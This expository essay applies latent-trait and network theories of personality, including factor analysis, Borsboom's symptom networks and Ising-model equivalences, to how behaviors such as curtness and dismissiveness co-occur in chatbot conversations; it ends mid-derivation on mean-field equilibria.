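# Network models of personality applied to language model behavior

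## Traits, questionnaires and language models

Suppose a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers a user's first question curtly and then becomes more likely to be dismissive later in the conversation, for instance by saying that a follow-up question hardly needs an answer. Curtness and dismissiveness are different behaviors, since a one-line reply can still take a question seriously, but people expect them to occur together. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) lists both "curt" and "dismissive" among the marks of an impolite assistant. Such a list does not explain why the behaviors go together.

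Psychology offers two explanations. On the latent-trait account, an unobserved trait, such as unfriendliness, causes both the curt answer and the dismissive one that follows. On the network account, the curt answer helps cause the dismissive one, and "unfriendliness" is a name for a cluster of behaviors that promote one another. A third possibility is character inference, in which the model estimates from its own curt answer what sort of character is speaking and continues in that character. The latent-trait and network accounts began as theories about people, and most of their vocabulary comes from personality questionnaires.

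### Items, factors and the Big Five

Textbooks usually define a personality trait as a characteristic pattern of thoughts, feelings and behaviors. Allen adds in *The Balance of Personality* that the word implies stability, so someone who scores high on extraversion should be sociable in different situations and over time. Researchers get these scores from questionnaires, in which people rate how far they agree with short statements, called items. The two example items used here are "I like parties" and "I like people." *State of the aRt personality research*, by Costantini, Epskamp and colleagues, teaches network analysis using data from 964 people who rated sixty statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

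Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. "I would rather stay home than go to a party" is a reverse-keyed item for extraversion. Before adding up the answers, the researcher reverses the scores on these items, so on a five-point scale an answer *x* becomes 6 − *x*, and a 2 counts as a 4. Questionnaires include such items because some people agree with nearly anything. A person who marks 5 on every item scores 5 on "I like parties" and, after reversal, 1 on the staying-home item, for an average of 3, the middle of the scale. If both items were keyed toward extraversion, this person would look like an extreme extravert. Response bias is the general name for a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labeled option, regardless of the item's content.

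When many people answer many items, the answers fall into groups that rise and fall together. The most widely used way of carving up those groups is the Five-Factor Model, or Big Five:

- extraversion (sociability, energy, talkativeness)
- agreeableness (kindness and cooperation)
- conscientiousness (order and self-control)
- neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood)
- openness to experience (curiosity, imagination)

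Using five personality traits is a convention supported by a lot of data, but some questionnaires use a different number. The sixty statements in Costantini and colleagues' data come from the HEXACO questionnaire, which adds honesty-humility as a sixth dimension.

Nobody observes extraversion itself. What the researcher has is a table of answers, and extraversion enters as a latent variable: an unobserved quantity that a statistical model posits in order to account for the observed ones. In factor analysis, the standard method, the model for each item is

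answer = loading × trait level + everything else

with answers and trait levels rescaled to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The factor loading is the strength with which the latent variable shows up in that item. "Everything else" covers whatever moves this one answer and no other, such as a bad party last weekend. Loadings have a direct consequence for correlations, the numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely two sets of answers move together. If "I like parties" has a loading of 0.8 on extraversion and "I like people" a loading of 0.6, the model predicts a correlation between them of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A reverse-keyed item, before the flip, has a negative loading.

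That prediction assumes local independence, which means that the answers are statistically independent once the latent trait is held fixed. In an invented example, 100 extraverts each have an 80% chance of liking parties and an independent 80% chance of liking people. For 100 introverts, both chances are 20%. The table gives the expected number who like people.

| | Among those who like parties | Among those who do not |
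| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraverts | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Introverts | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Everyone | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

In the bottom row, liking parties seems to predict liking people strongly, since 68% of those who like parties also like people, compared with 32% of those who don't. But it has no predictive value within either group, because 80% of extraverts and 20% of introverts like people whether or not they like parties. The association comes entirely from combining the two groups. Costantini and colleagues conclude that factor analysis treats every correlation between personality items as spurious, meaning that a third variable produces it and neither item affects the other.

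Now let liking parties have an effect of its own. People who enjoy parties go to more of them, spend more evenings in good company, and come to like people better; liking people makes the next party more attractive. Costantini and colleagues tell a similar story about going to parties and having many friends: partygoers meet more people, and people with more friends get more invitations. If this happens, the top row of the table changes. Extraverts who like parties will like people more often than extraverts who do not, and local independence fails. With enough influence of this kind, the correlation in the bottom row could appear with no extraversion in the picture at all. (In real data nobody can sort respondents into the two upper rows, because extraversion is exactly what nobody observes. Much of the difficulty in comparing the accounts starts there.)

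A researcher can use factor analysis to summarize which answers go together without believing that extraversion causes anything. Wilt et al. (2012), commenting on an early statement of the network account, distinguish two positions. The more popular one is that liking parties and liking people have something in common, namely extraversion. Theorists in the Five-Factor tradition also hold that extraversion causes these narrower tendencies to go together. Only this second position conflicts with the network account, and the rest of this report calls it the "latent-trait account".

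### How a model gets from one reply to the next

To apply either account to a language model, we need to know what could connect an early reply with a later one. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model's weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and its context determine the probabilities. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines the context as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. For recent Claude models, the context can run to a million tokens.

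A conversation is a series of such runs on a growing text. When the user sends a third message, the input is the first message, the first reply, the second message, the second reply and then the new message. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so a developer has to supply the earlier messages again to hold a conversation. The curt first answer is therefore part of the input text at every later turn.

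The weights, meanwhile, do not change. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, observe that an agent built on such a model and run without outside memory is therefore as capable on its last day as on its first. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, survey research methods that do update a model's parameters while people are using it. Ordinary chatbots do not work this way, and the argument here concerns models with fixed weights.

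A new conversation therefore starts without the old one. The curt answer no longer affects the model, because it did so only through the context, which is gone. However, Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, describes a memory feature in which the model writes notes during one conversation and the software inserts them at the start of the next. The tutorial also describes compaction, in which the model summarizes a conversation that is nearing the size limit and the summary replaces the original text. Both features still give the model the past as text, though a summary could easily keep the content of a curt answer and lose its tone.

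A person who has snapped at a colleague may stay irritated for an hour without saying another word, and the irritation is a bodily state that no transcript records. In a model with fixed weights, by contrast, anything that carries over from the first reply to the fifth must do so through the context. The context can include reasoning that the user never sees, which Anthropic's newer models keep from one turn to the next by default. Software often saves computation by storing intermediate results for text the model has already processed, but those results follow from the text and the weights, so they add no further memory.

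This lets experimenters rewrite one side of the past, which psychologists cannot do. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced each of the model's replies except the last with the single word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations and five models, the average task score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, and the scores measure performance on tasks such as arithmetic and database queries rather than manners, but it came from changing only the model's side of the record. Shortening the text does not explain the effect, because on a smaller set of 264 conversations, replacements as long as the original replies raised scores by 0.068, about as much as one-word replacements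 did (0.069).

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the opening example because it examines style as well as errors. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations from chat logs, then used a second model to flag replies that wrongly carried over something from an earlier assistant reply, such as its assumptions, its code or a false fact. The second model flagged 104 of 729 turns, about 14%. For the three most common kinds of error, which made up 96 cases, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated filler of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies. None of the 96 errors remained. This is not very surprising, because the filler consisted of encyclopedia passages and so contained no old mistakes to repeat. Still, it shows that the errors came from the content of the earlier replies and not from the length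 of the context alone.

Most of these cases are examples of carryover, as when one curt reply leads to another. Carryover is the rise in the probability of a behavior caused by the same behavior earlier in the context. The opening example is spillover, the change in one behavior or trait score when a different one is elicited. Carryover is easier to find but provides less evidence about traits, since a trait is supposed to connect different behaviors.

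### Four ways to change what a model does

To study spillover, an experimenter must first induce a behavior. The methods for doing this differ in which part of the system they act on.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message, and it counts as part of the context. *LLM Persona Unlearning* uses a system prompt for impoliteness that instructs the model to be sharp-tongued and condescending and to treat the user as a nuisance, while still providing the information.

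Examples placed in a model's context show a behavior instead of describing it. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) gave models eight sample answers that expressed a chosen trait before asking a new question. Such examples appear in the context as the model's own earlier replies do, so they are a natural substitute for those replies.

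Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, usually using a small, specialized set of texts. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned with 50 demonstrations per trait. In separate runs, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favors those that score high on the trait. The change persists in every new conversation, though nothing in the context indicates it.

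As a model processes its context, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen direction to these activations while the model generates text, without changing the weights or the input text. One common way to find a direction for curtness is to average the activations over curt replies and subtract the average over friendly ones.

A curt answer can affect a later reply only as text in the context, but this does not settle the dispute, because the model computes activations from the context before it produces the next word. These activations might include an overall level of unfriendliness, recomputed at each turn from the whole conversation, that contributes to both curt and dismissive wording. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured activations at the first token of each answer and found that those for replies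 with and without a given behavior, such as refusing a request, tend to occupy different regions. This finding is consistent with a common state behind several behaviors, but also with a separate state for each behavior and influences between them.

To test whether a curt reply makes a later dismissive reply more likely, an experimenter can keep the weights and the user's messages the same and measure the probability of a dismissive reply at turn five, first with a curt reply at turn one and then with a neutral reply in its place. If the probability is higher after the curt reply, that reply caused the difference. Neither a rude user nor a permanent unfriendliness in the weights can explain it, because the user's messages and the weights were the same both times. The comparison does not show whether the earlier behavior affects the later one directly or through something the two share.

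## The network theory of personality

Mõttus and Allerhand write in *Why do traits come together?* that the tendency of particular thoughts, feelings and behaviors to occur together is one of the most pervasive phenomena in personality. Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012) give the network explanation for this tendency in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*. The two example items used so far come from their paper.

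### Components and links

Cramer and colleagues call the elements of a personality its components. A feeling, a thought or a habit counts as a component if it has its own pattern of causes and effects. "I like parties" and "I enjoy going to parties" are probably one component, because anything that raises agreement with one item will raise agreement with the other. Liking parties and liking people are separate components. A new baby can put someone off parties without changing how much they like people, and liking people has many effects unrelated to parties, such as long phone calls.

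This criterion allows for latent variables on a small scale. Two near-synonymous items correlate because they measure the same component, as a factor analyst would expect. Network theorists and factor analysts disagree about whether a broader trait, extraversion, explains the correlation between liking parties and liking people in the same way.

Cramer and colleagues allow several kinds of links between components. Some are causal in the everyday sense, as when going to parties leads to meeting people. Others are homeostatic, meaning that a regulating process in the body ties two components together. *A network theory of mental disorders* (Borsboom, 2017) gives the example of appetite and sleep, which both interact with the biological clock, so a disturbance of one is likely to come with a disturbance of the other. Still other links are logical, or nearly so. For example, anyone who dislikes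 people will find parties harder to enjoy, because parties consist largely of people.

Some of these support the theory more than others. The biological clock looks like a small common cause. A logical link involves no process that unfolds over time, and it may be no more than an overlap in meaning between two questionnaire items. Only the causal links clearly distinguish the network account from its rival.

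On this account, extraversion is a name for the cluster. Cramer and colleagues compare a trait to a flock of birds. A flock can form without a leader if each bird responds to its neighbors, so explaining how every bird moves also explains the flock. The latent trait corresponds to an invisible lead bird that an observer might infer because the flock turns as if something were in charge.

Several psychologists commented on the paper, and Cramer and colleagues replied in *Measurable Like Temperature or Mereological Like Flocking?* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) use the same term in a later commentary on Borsboom's theory to say that symptoms are parts of a disorder rather than effects of it.

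Temperature is the standard example of a common cause. The Santa Fe Institute's *Psychological Network Models*, a textbook chapter, contrasts a set of thermometers with an economic index. Thermometers in a room give the same reading because the room's temperature causes all their readings, so heating one thermometer changes only its own reading. An economic index summarizes companies that do business with one another. If a large company fails, its suppliers lose business, and the index falls by more than that company's share.

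### States, traits and equilibrium

Cramer and colleagues explain the stability of personality as an "equilibrium", a term from their paper's title. Links that run in both directions, like those between liking parties and liking people, form feedback loops. A person's network settles into a pattern that its links and outside influences can maintain. Cramer and colleagues identify the trait with this settled pattern and treat a passing state, such as a sociable week, as a temporary departure from it.

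A small invented model shows how this could work. Suppose each of the two components has a resting level, and we measure each component by its distance from that level. Each week, a component's distance is 60% of its own distance the week before plus 30% of the other's. Now suppose one very good party raises liking for parties by 1.

| Weeks after the party | Liking parties | Liking people | Liking parties, if there were no link |
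| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The party had no direct effect on liking people, but the link raises it anyway and makes the whole disturbance last much longer. Eventually both components return to rest. If the coupling were 40% instead of 30%, their distances from rest would always add up to 1, and the effect of the party would never fade. With any stronger coupling, both would grow forever. People's enthusiasm doesn't grow without limit, so a realistic model of strong links needs a ceiling.

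Researchers call a component central if it has many or strong links to other components, and they measure centrality in several ways. Cramer and colleagues propose that activating a central component makes its neighbors more likely to become active. If liking people is central to extraversion, a change in it should alter the rest of the cluster more than a change in a less central component, such as enjoying loud music.

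The example takes the resting levels as given, so it leaves out most of what a trait theory has to explain. Extraverts have high resting levels on many components at once, and it is not obvious why they would if those levels have no common cause.

### Mutualism and other forerunners

Intelligence researchers had already faced this problem. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on all the others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*. In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed an alternative, the mutualism model, in which mental abilities help one another develop. For example, better short-term memory allows better strategies, which make better use of memory. The Santa Fe Institute chapter treats this model as the root of the network approach in psychology.

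The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

growth of *X*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*X*ᵢ(1 − *X*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*X*ᵢ*X*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

Here *X*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is its growth rate, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. *M*ᵢⱼ is the help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

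*X*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*X*ⱼ

so each ability ends at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

The chapter simulates 500 people with twelve abilities each, setting every *M*ᵢⱼ to 0.05. It draws the twelve limits separately for each person, with an average of 10, so nobody is gifted across the board from the start. Solving the second equation with these values puts the average ability at about 22, and any two abilities correlate at about 0.27. All the correlations are positive even though the model contains no *g*. (The help has to stay weak. With twelve abilities, growth runs away once *M* reaches 1/11, a situation the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction".)

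The same reasoning applies to extraversion. If a person's resting level on each component depends partly on the others, people who start with unrelated strengths and weaknesses will end up differing in overall extraversion. The model shows that this is possible but gives no reason to think it happens in people. Scores on real mental tests might correlate both because abilities strengthen each other and because they share causes.

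In 1995, Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed a forerunner of the theory within personality psychology. They described personality as a cognitive-affective system, a network of interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and skills that activate or inhibit one another. They wanted to explain why a person's behavior varies across situations in a consistent way. For example, a child may hit back whenever other children tease him but never when an adult scolds him. In their model, the stable part of personality is the pattern of connections, and the situation determines which parts of the network become active.

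### The questionnaire data

Cramer and colleagues illustrated their theory with data from 500 first-year students who had completed the NEO-PI, a standard Big Five questionnaire with 240 items. A simple five-factor model, in which every item depends on just one of the five traits, fitted the answers badly. The 240 items have 28,920 variances and covariances. The model has 490 adjustable numbers: a loading and a leftover variance for each item, plus ten correlations among the traits. That leaves 28,430 degrees of freedom. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the model's correlations are from the observed ones, was 60,839, but it should be near 28,430 if the model is exactly right.

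Some of the excess comes from using so many items with so few people, but the usual correction removes only about a sixth of the total. The simple model is wrong, but that is weak evidence for a network because few trait theorists would defend the simple model. The NEO-PI itself divides each trait into six narrower facets with eight items each, and two items about warmth should share more than their link to extraversion. A model that includes the facets, or lets an item depend on two traits, would fit better while still explaining every correlation by latent causes.

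The network was not put to a comparable test either. Cramer and colleagues drew a graph with the items as nodes and the correlations between them as links. A graph that uses all 28,680 correlations among 240 items matches the data perfectly, whatever produced the correlations. As Wilt and colleagues noted in their commentary, Cramer and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithms needed to measure network models did not yet exist.

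In the graph, the items for extraversion and agreeableness were intertwined, although the Big Five treats them as separate traits. That fits the idea that much of extraversion depends on liking people. Wilt and colleagues saw a possible test here, because factor analysts usually find that agreeableness groups with conscientiousness and low neuroticism, while extraversion groups with openness. But the items could also be intertwined because their content overlaps. Warmth is one of the NEO-PI's extraversion facets, and a warm person is hard to distinguish from an agreeable one.

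### Borsboom's theory of mental disorders

The network approach became popular in clinical psychology, where its causal claims are easier to believe. It is easy to see how insomnia causes fatigue, for example, even without a theory of depression. In 2017 Borsboom, one of Cramer's co-authors, turned the approach into an explicit theory of mental disorders. He contrasts them with lung cancer, where a single tumor can cause chest pain, shortness of breath and bloody coughing, and treating the tumor relieves all three. Decades of research have found no such common cause for most mental disorders. Borsboom argues that none exists because the symptoms cause each other.

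He states the theory as five principles:

- Interactions among the components of a network characterize a disorder best.
- The components are the symptoms that diagnostic manuals already list.
- The links between them are direct causal connections.
- Some symptoms have tighter links than others, and these tight groups are what clinicians recognize as disorders.
- In a strongly connected network, symptoms keep activating one another after the original cause has gone.

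Symptoms that strongly influence one another tend to load on the same factor, so Borsboom reads existing factor analyses as a first approximation to the network. By the same reasoning, the Big Five factors would appear in questionnaire data even if the network account of personality were true.

Tight groups can still be connected to each other. Borsboom calls symptoms that belong to more than one disorder "bridge symptoms". For example, someone who sleeps badly after a trauma may become tired and unable to concentrate. These are also symptoms of depression, which can then develop through them. *Network Architectures of Personality and Its Pathology*, a 2025 chapter that applies the theory to personality disorders, reports direct associations between symptoms of major depression and those of borderline personality disorder.

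The last principle is hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause is removed. Borsboom describes four phases. At first the network is dormant. Then an outside event, such as the death of a partner, activates some symptoms. Activation spreads along the links to other symptoms. If the links are strong enough, the symptoms sustain one another and the person stays depressed long after the event. If the links are weak, the symptoms may look the same at their worst but fade with time, which is how Borsboom understands normal grief. He therefore defines mental health by what happens after a disturbance. By this definition, a grieving person can have a healthy network despite many symptoms. Medication can suppress all of a person's symptoms and still leave the network vulnerable.

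Borsboom calls influences from outside the network the external field. These influences may still come from inside the person. Inflammation, for instance, can cause fatigue, but it belongs to the external field because no node stands for it. An outside influence may affect a single symptom or several at once, and one that affects several is a common cause of them. Borsboom therefore accepts that symptoms can have common causes, but he rejects the latent-trait view that the disorder is such a cause.

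### Objections and replies

In *The Limited Utility of Network Models*, Schimmack and Gere (2012) complained that it was unclear what Cramer and colleagues meant by the "activation" of a personality component. The meaning is fairly plain for a symptom such as insomnia, which a person either has this week or does not. It is harder to say when a standing preference, such as "I like people", is active. Questionnaire items can also combine several things. Wilt and colleagues contrast "feel anxious" with "feel anxious when interacting with other people", which adds a situation to the feeling.

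Borsboom's later work contains a partial reply. It defines two symptoms as causally connected if changing the state of one would change the probabilities of the other's states. Under this definition, a component needs only a state that something could change, so a rating from 1 to 5 might qualify even though it doesn't switch on or off. Researchers still have to explain how to change how much a person likes people without also changing how much they like parties, and for many personality items no one has a good method of doing this.

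Schimmack and Gere also objected that the links in a graph of correlations are not causal paths. Life satisfaction might be linked to many personality items because it influences them or because they all influence it, and the graph would look the same in either case. They recommended structural equation modeling, in which the researcher specifies a causal theory in advance and checks whether it can reproduce the observed correlations, preferably using data that carry information about causes, such as data from twin studies. When Schimmack republished the commentary in 2019, he added that network research had so far produced pretty pictures of item clusters but no new insight into what causes depression.

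Network researchers largely accept the point about correlations. Borsboom cites findings that many pairs of symptoms remain associated after controlling for all the others, but he calls this evidence indirect. Researchers can control only for what they have measured, so a hidden common cause could still explain the associations. His other grounds include how easily clinicians and patients can describe one symptom leading to another. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, a critical assessment of the theory, raises the concern that a connection can make sense to people without being real. Experimenters can show that insomnia causes fatigue by keeping people awake, but no comparable experiment supports a causal link between liking parties and liking people.

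Schimmack and Gere compared neuroticism to the change of seasons, which makes individual birds flock together. This is a good reply to the invisible leading bird, because seasons are real, act on every bird and exist apart from the flock. But a season explains only why birds gather in autumn, not why a bird's neighbors swerve when it swerves away from a hawk. The two explanations can both be true of the same flock, and Borsboom's external field can include the season. To find out how much the birds influence one another, an observer would have to startle one and watch the rest.

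Another problem is that the theory is about what happens inside one person over time, but the students in Cramer and colleagues' data each filled in the questionnaire once, so the correlations describe differences between students. Correlations between people and within one person can even have opposite signs. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer errors than slow typists, but any one typist makes more errors when speeding up. Hoekstra, de Ron and colleagues (2026), including Borsboom, agree in *Mapping the dynamics of idiographic network models to the network theory of psychopathology* that the mismatch is common and that it complicates using such data as evidence for or against the theory.

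The obvious remedy is to question the same person many times, often by phone several times a day, and estimate a separate network for each individual. Researchers have done this to test whether people with disorders have more strongly connected networks, as Borsboom's theory predicts. Hoekstra and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with many studies finding the predicted association and others finding none. De Vos and colleagues found it in networks averaged over a group but not in the networks of individuals.

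Part of the trouble may lie in the statistics. Hoekstra and colleagues took a network of nine depressive symptoms, estimated from data on 8,973 twins, and simulated what happens as its links get stronger. They used the Ising model, a probability model of two-valued nodes in which linked nodes tend to take the same value. With absent symptoms coded as 0, stronger links made the ill state more stable and the healthy state less so, as the theory predicts, provided the symptoms tended to be absent to begin with. With absent symptoms coded as −1, stronger links could stabilize both states, because a link then adds weight when both symptoms are absent as well as when both are present. Under the 0 coding, it adds weight only when both are present. They also simulated the linear model that most studies of individuals use, which works like the party example above with random disturbances added. This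 model has only one resting state, so it cannot represent getting stuck in another, and stronger links made its scores more variable but not higher.

Personality seems to fit the −1 coding better. Staying home and not caring for company can reinforce each other just as parties and friendships do, so stronger links might make both introverts and extraverts firmer in their traits. If so, equally strong links in extraverts and introverts would not count against a network account of extraversion, though equally strong links in people with and without depression would be harder to reconcile with Borsboom's account of depression.

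Centrality is also hard to interpret. Schimmack and Gere pointed out that factor loadings already provide similar information. For example, suppose a single trait causes three items, with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the items don't influence each other. Their correlations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Adding up each item's links gives 0.80 for the first item, 0.72 for the second and 0.56 for the third. The item with the highest loading is the most central, but changing it would not affect the others. Centrality therefore has the meaning Cramer and colleagues give it only if the links are already known to be influences. In that case, a push to a central component should spread further than an equal push to a peripheral one, which can be tested.

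Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012) argued in *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by* that nodes should differ in kind as well as in centrality and connectivity, and that a realistic model requires organizing constructs such as needs and comparators. A comparator checks the present situation against a desired one, as a thermostat does. A lonely person seeks company and stops after getting enough, because company meets a need. In a network of positive links between seeing people and wanting to see them, company would instead make the person want more of it. Wilt and colleagues similarly wanted to add desire to the feelings, behaviors and thoughts that Cramer and colleagues had included.

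A network theorist can add goals as nodes, as Mischel and Shoda did in 1995, and negative links could represent the satisfied need. But suppose a need for company drives party-going, talkativeness and making friends, and these behaviors have little effect on one another. The network then consists mainly of links between the need and each behavior. The need is a common cause, so the network account has become the latent-trait account with a more informative label on the trait.

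Biology raises the same difficulty. Cramer and colleagues contrasted two accounts of inheritance. In the first, genes affect neuroticism, which then affects every item. In the second, which they favored, genes affect each item separately. Wilt and colleagues preferred a third account, in which genes build biological systems that influence feelings, behavior, thought and desire together. This view is still in use in *Psychological traits and their explanation* (Corr and McNaughton, 2026), which attributes certain personality traits to the sensitivities of neural systems. Borsboom's theory can accommodate such a system in three ways: as part of what a symptom consists of, as the mechanism behind a link, or as an influence from the external field. Discovering a neural system behind extraversion would therefore not by itself refute the network account. Refuting it would require evidence that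 the system accounts for the correlations among the components, and that changing one component while holding the system fixed leaves the others unchanged.

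## What correlations between answers can and cannot show

The latent-trait and network accounts both start from the observation that certain behaviors tend to occur together, but correlations cannot always show which account is right. For behaviors that are simply present or absent, a network of mutual influences and a hidden trait can give every pattern of behaviors exactly the same probability.

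### Three behaviors in an Ising model

The proof uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism and which Hoekstra and colleagues used to simulate depressive symptoms. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, describe the form that psychologists use. Each node *x*ᵢ has the value +1 if the behavior is present and −1 if it is absent. A pattern is a full list of values, one for each node, and every pattern has a weight:

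weight = exp(Σ *τ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ)

Here *τ*ᵢ is the outside push on node *i*, *J*ᵢⱼ is the coupling between nodes *i* and *j*, and the second sum counts each pair once. A positive coupling raises the weight of patterns in which the two nodes agree and lowers the weight of patterns in which they disagree. A pattern's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all patterns' weights.

Consider a network of three chatbot behaviors: curtness, dismissiveness and sarcasm. If every coupling is 0.5 and there is no outside push, the eight possible patterns have only two different weights.

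| Pattern | How many | Exponent | Weight of each | Probability of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three present, or all three absent | 2 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.356 |
| One behavior differs from the other two | 6 | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.048 |

Each behavior is present half the time, since nothing in the model makes presence more likely than absence. The patterns that include curtness therefore have a total probability of 0.5. The two patterns that include both curtness and dismissiveness have a total probability of 0.356 + 0.048 = 0.404. If curtness is present, the probability of dismissiveness is therefore 0.404 / 0.5, or 0.81, and the probability of sarcasm is the same. The correlation between any two of the behaviors is 0.61.

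### The same probabilities from a hidden trait

Now remove the links and see whether a latent variable can reproduce the table. Let *S* be the sum of the three values, so *S* is 3, 1, −1 or −3. Squaring it gives

*S*² = 3 + 2(*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃)

because each *x*ᵢ² is 1. The products in the brackets are the ones that appear in the Ising weight. With a coupling of *J* for every pair, the weight is therefore exp(*JS*²/2) times a constant, and the constant cancels when we divide by the total.

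The next step is a standard fact about the normal distribution. If *θ* is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and E stands for the average over all values of *θ*, then

exp(*a*²*S*²/2) = E[exp(*aθS*)]

Set *a*² equal to the coupling *J*. The left side is then the Ising weight. The right side no longer contains any product of two behaviors, and since *S* is a sum, it splits into one factor per behavior:

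exp(*aθS*) = exp(*aθx*₁) × exp(*aθx*₂) × exp(*aθx*₃)

For a fixed *θ*, a probability that splits in this way means that the behaviors are independent. This is local independence, and *θ* plays the part of the latent trait. The probability that a behavior is present is

e^(*aθ*) / (e^(*aθ*) + e^(−*aθ*))

With a coupling of 0.5, *a* is 0.71. A chatbot's probability of showing each behavior is then 0.80 if *θ* = 1, 0.50 if *θ* = 0, and 0.20 if *θ* = −1. As with the extraverts and introverts earlier, the behaviors correlate only across chatbots with different values of *θ*. Averaging over *θ* gives a probability of 0.81 for dismissiveness given curtness, the same as in the network.

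The match with the network is exact only for a particular distribution of the trait. To make the probabilities add up, the bell curve has to be multiplied by (e^(*aθ*) + e^(−*aθ*))³, which puts more chatbots at the extremes. In this example, the resulting distribution has two low humps, near 1.8 and −1.8. An ordinary bell curve would give slightly different frequencies, but Epskamp and colleagues note that when the links are weak, the required distribution is close to a bell curve.

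The mathematician Mark Kac applied this identity to magnets in the 1960s. Marsman and colleagues brought it into psychological measurement in 2015, in a form that allows unequal couplings. Kruis and Maris showed in *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) that the version with equal couplings is the same as the Rasch model, a standard test-scoring model in which one ability determines the chance of a correct answer to every question. A similar result holds for scores that vary by degree. According to the Santa Fe Institute chapter, the mutualism model of intelligence is equivalent to a single-factor model if all abilities strengthen each other equally.

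Kruis and Maris add selection as a third explanation for the same data. Suppose the three behaviors are unrelated, but a researcher studies only chatbots that reviewers describe as having a strong character. Reviewers mostly say this when all three behaviors are present or all three are absent. The behaviors will then correlate among the chatbots in the study, even though no shared trait causes them and they don't influence each other.

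Correlations can still rule out some explanations. Epskamp and colleagues give an example of a network of three behaviors in which the middle one is linked to each of the others, but the outer two are not linked to each other. Once the value of the middle behavior is known, the outer two are independent. A single common cause of all three could not produce this pattern, because the middle behavior would reflect the cause only imperfectly, and the outer two would remain correlated even after its value was known. The latent-variable version of this network needs two traits, one that raises all three behaviors and a second that raises one outer behavior while lowering the other.

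A latent model can always match the network, but sometimes only with extra traits that nobody would otherwise propose. Tests that count the traits use this fact. The reverse inference, that a trait exists because one trait is enough, is even weaker, since a network with equal links or suitable selection would fit the data equally well.

### Forcing a behavior

The two models make different predictions when someone changes a behavior instead of observing it. Suppose an experimenter forces the chatbot to be curt and leaves everything else alone. If *θ* causes all three behaviors, the intervention does not change *θ*, so dismissiveness and sarcasm stay at 0.5.

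In the network, forcing curtness raises the probability of both sarcasm and dismissiveness. If sarcasm is also present, the two together raise the probability of dismissiveness to 0.88. If sarcasm is absent, its absence cancels the effect of the curtness, and the probability of dismissiveness is 0.5. Once the network has settled, sarcasm and dismissiveness each have a probability of 0.81.

| | Probability of dismissiveness, given that curtness is present |
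| --- | --- |
| Either model, curtness observed | 0.81 |
| Network, curtness forced | 0.81 |
| Common cause, curtness forced | 0.50 |

Epskamp and colleagues give the example of insomnia and feelings of worthlessness. If the link between them is real, treating the insomnia should reduce the feelings of worthlessness, but if depression causes both, a treatment that affects only sleep should not. As further tests, they suggest changing the strength of the links and following the system closely over time. Finding the latent variable independently, for example as a shortage of some chemical in the brain, would refute the network.

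The test requires an intervention that changes one behavior without acting on the trait. This is hard to do with language models, because a model may use its own forced reply as evidence about the character it is playing. The other behaviors would then become more common even if their correlations came from a common cause rather than from direct effects on each other.

### Strong links and two stable states

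Time matters because strongly linked networks can get stuck. The reason is easiest to see in a large network where every node has *k* neighbors and every coupling is *J*. Let *m* be the average value of a node, from −1 (always absent) to +1 (always present). The mean-field approximation replaces the actual values of a node's neighbors with this average, so the neighbors exert a total push of *kJm*. An Ising node under a push *h* has an average value of tanh(*h*), an S-shaped function that equals zero at zero and levels off at −1 and +1. But the node is itself a typical node, so its average must also be *m*:

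*m* = tanh(*kJm*)

The network can maintain any value of *m* that satisfies this equation. We can find one by starting with any value, calculating the right side, substituting the result for *m*, and repeating. The table shows the results for ten neighbors. The calculation starts with a slight tendency toward presence when the coupling is strong and with nearly everything present when it is weak.

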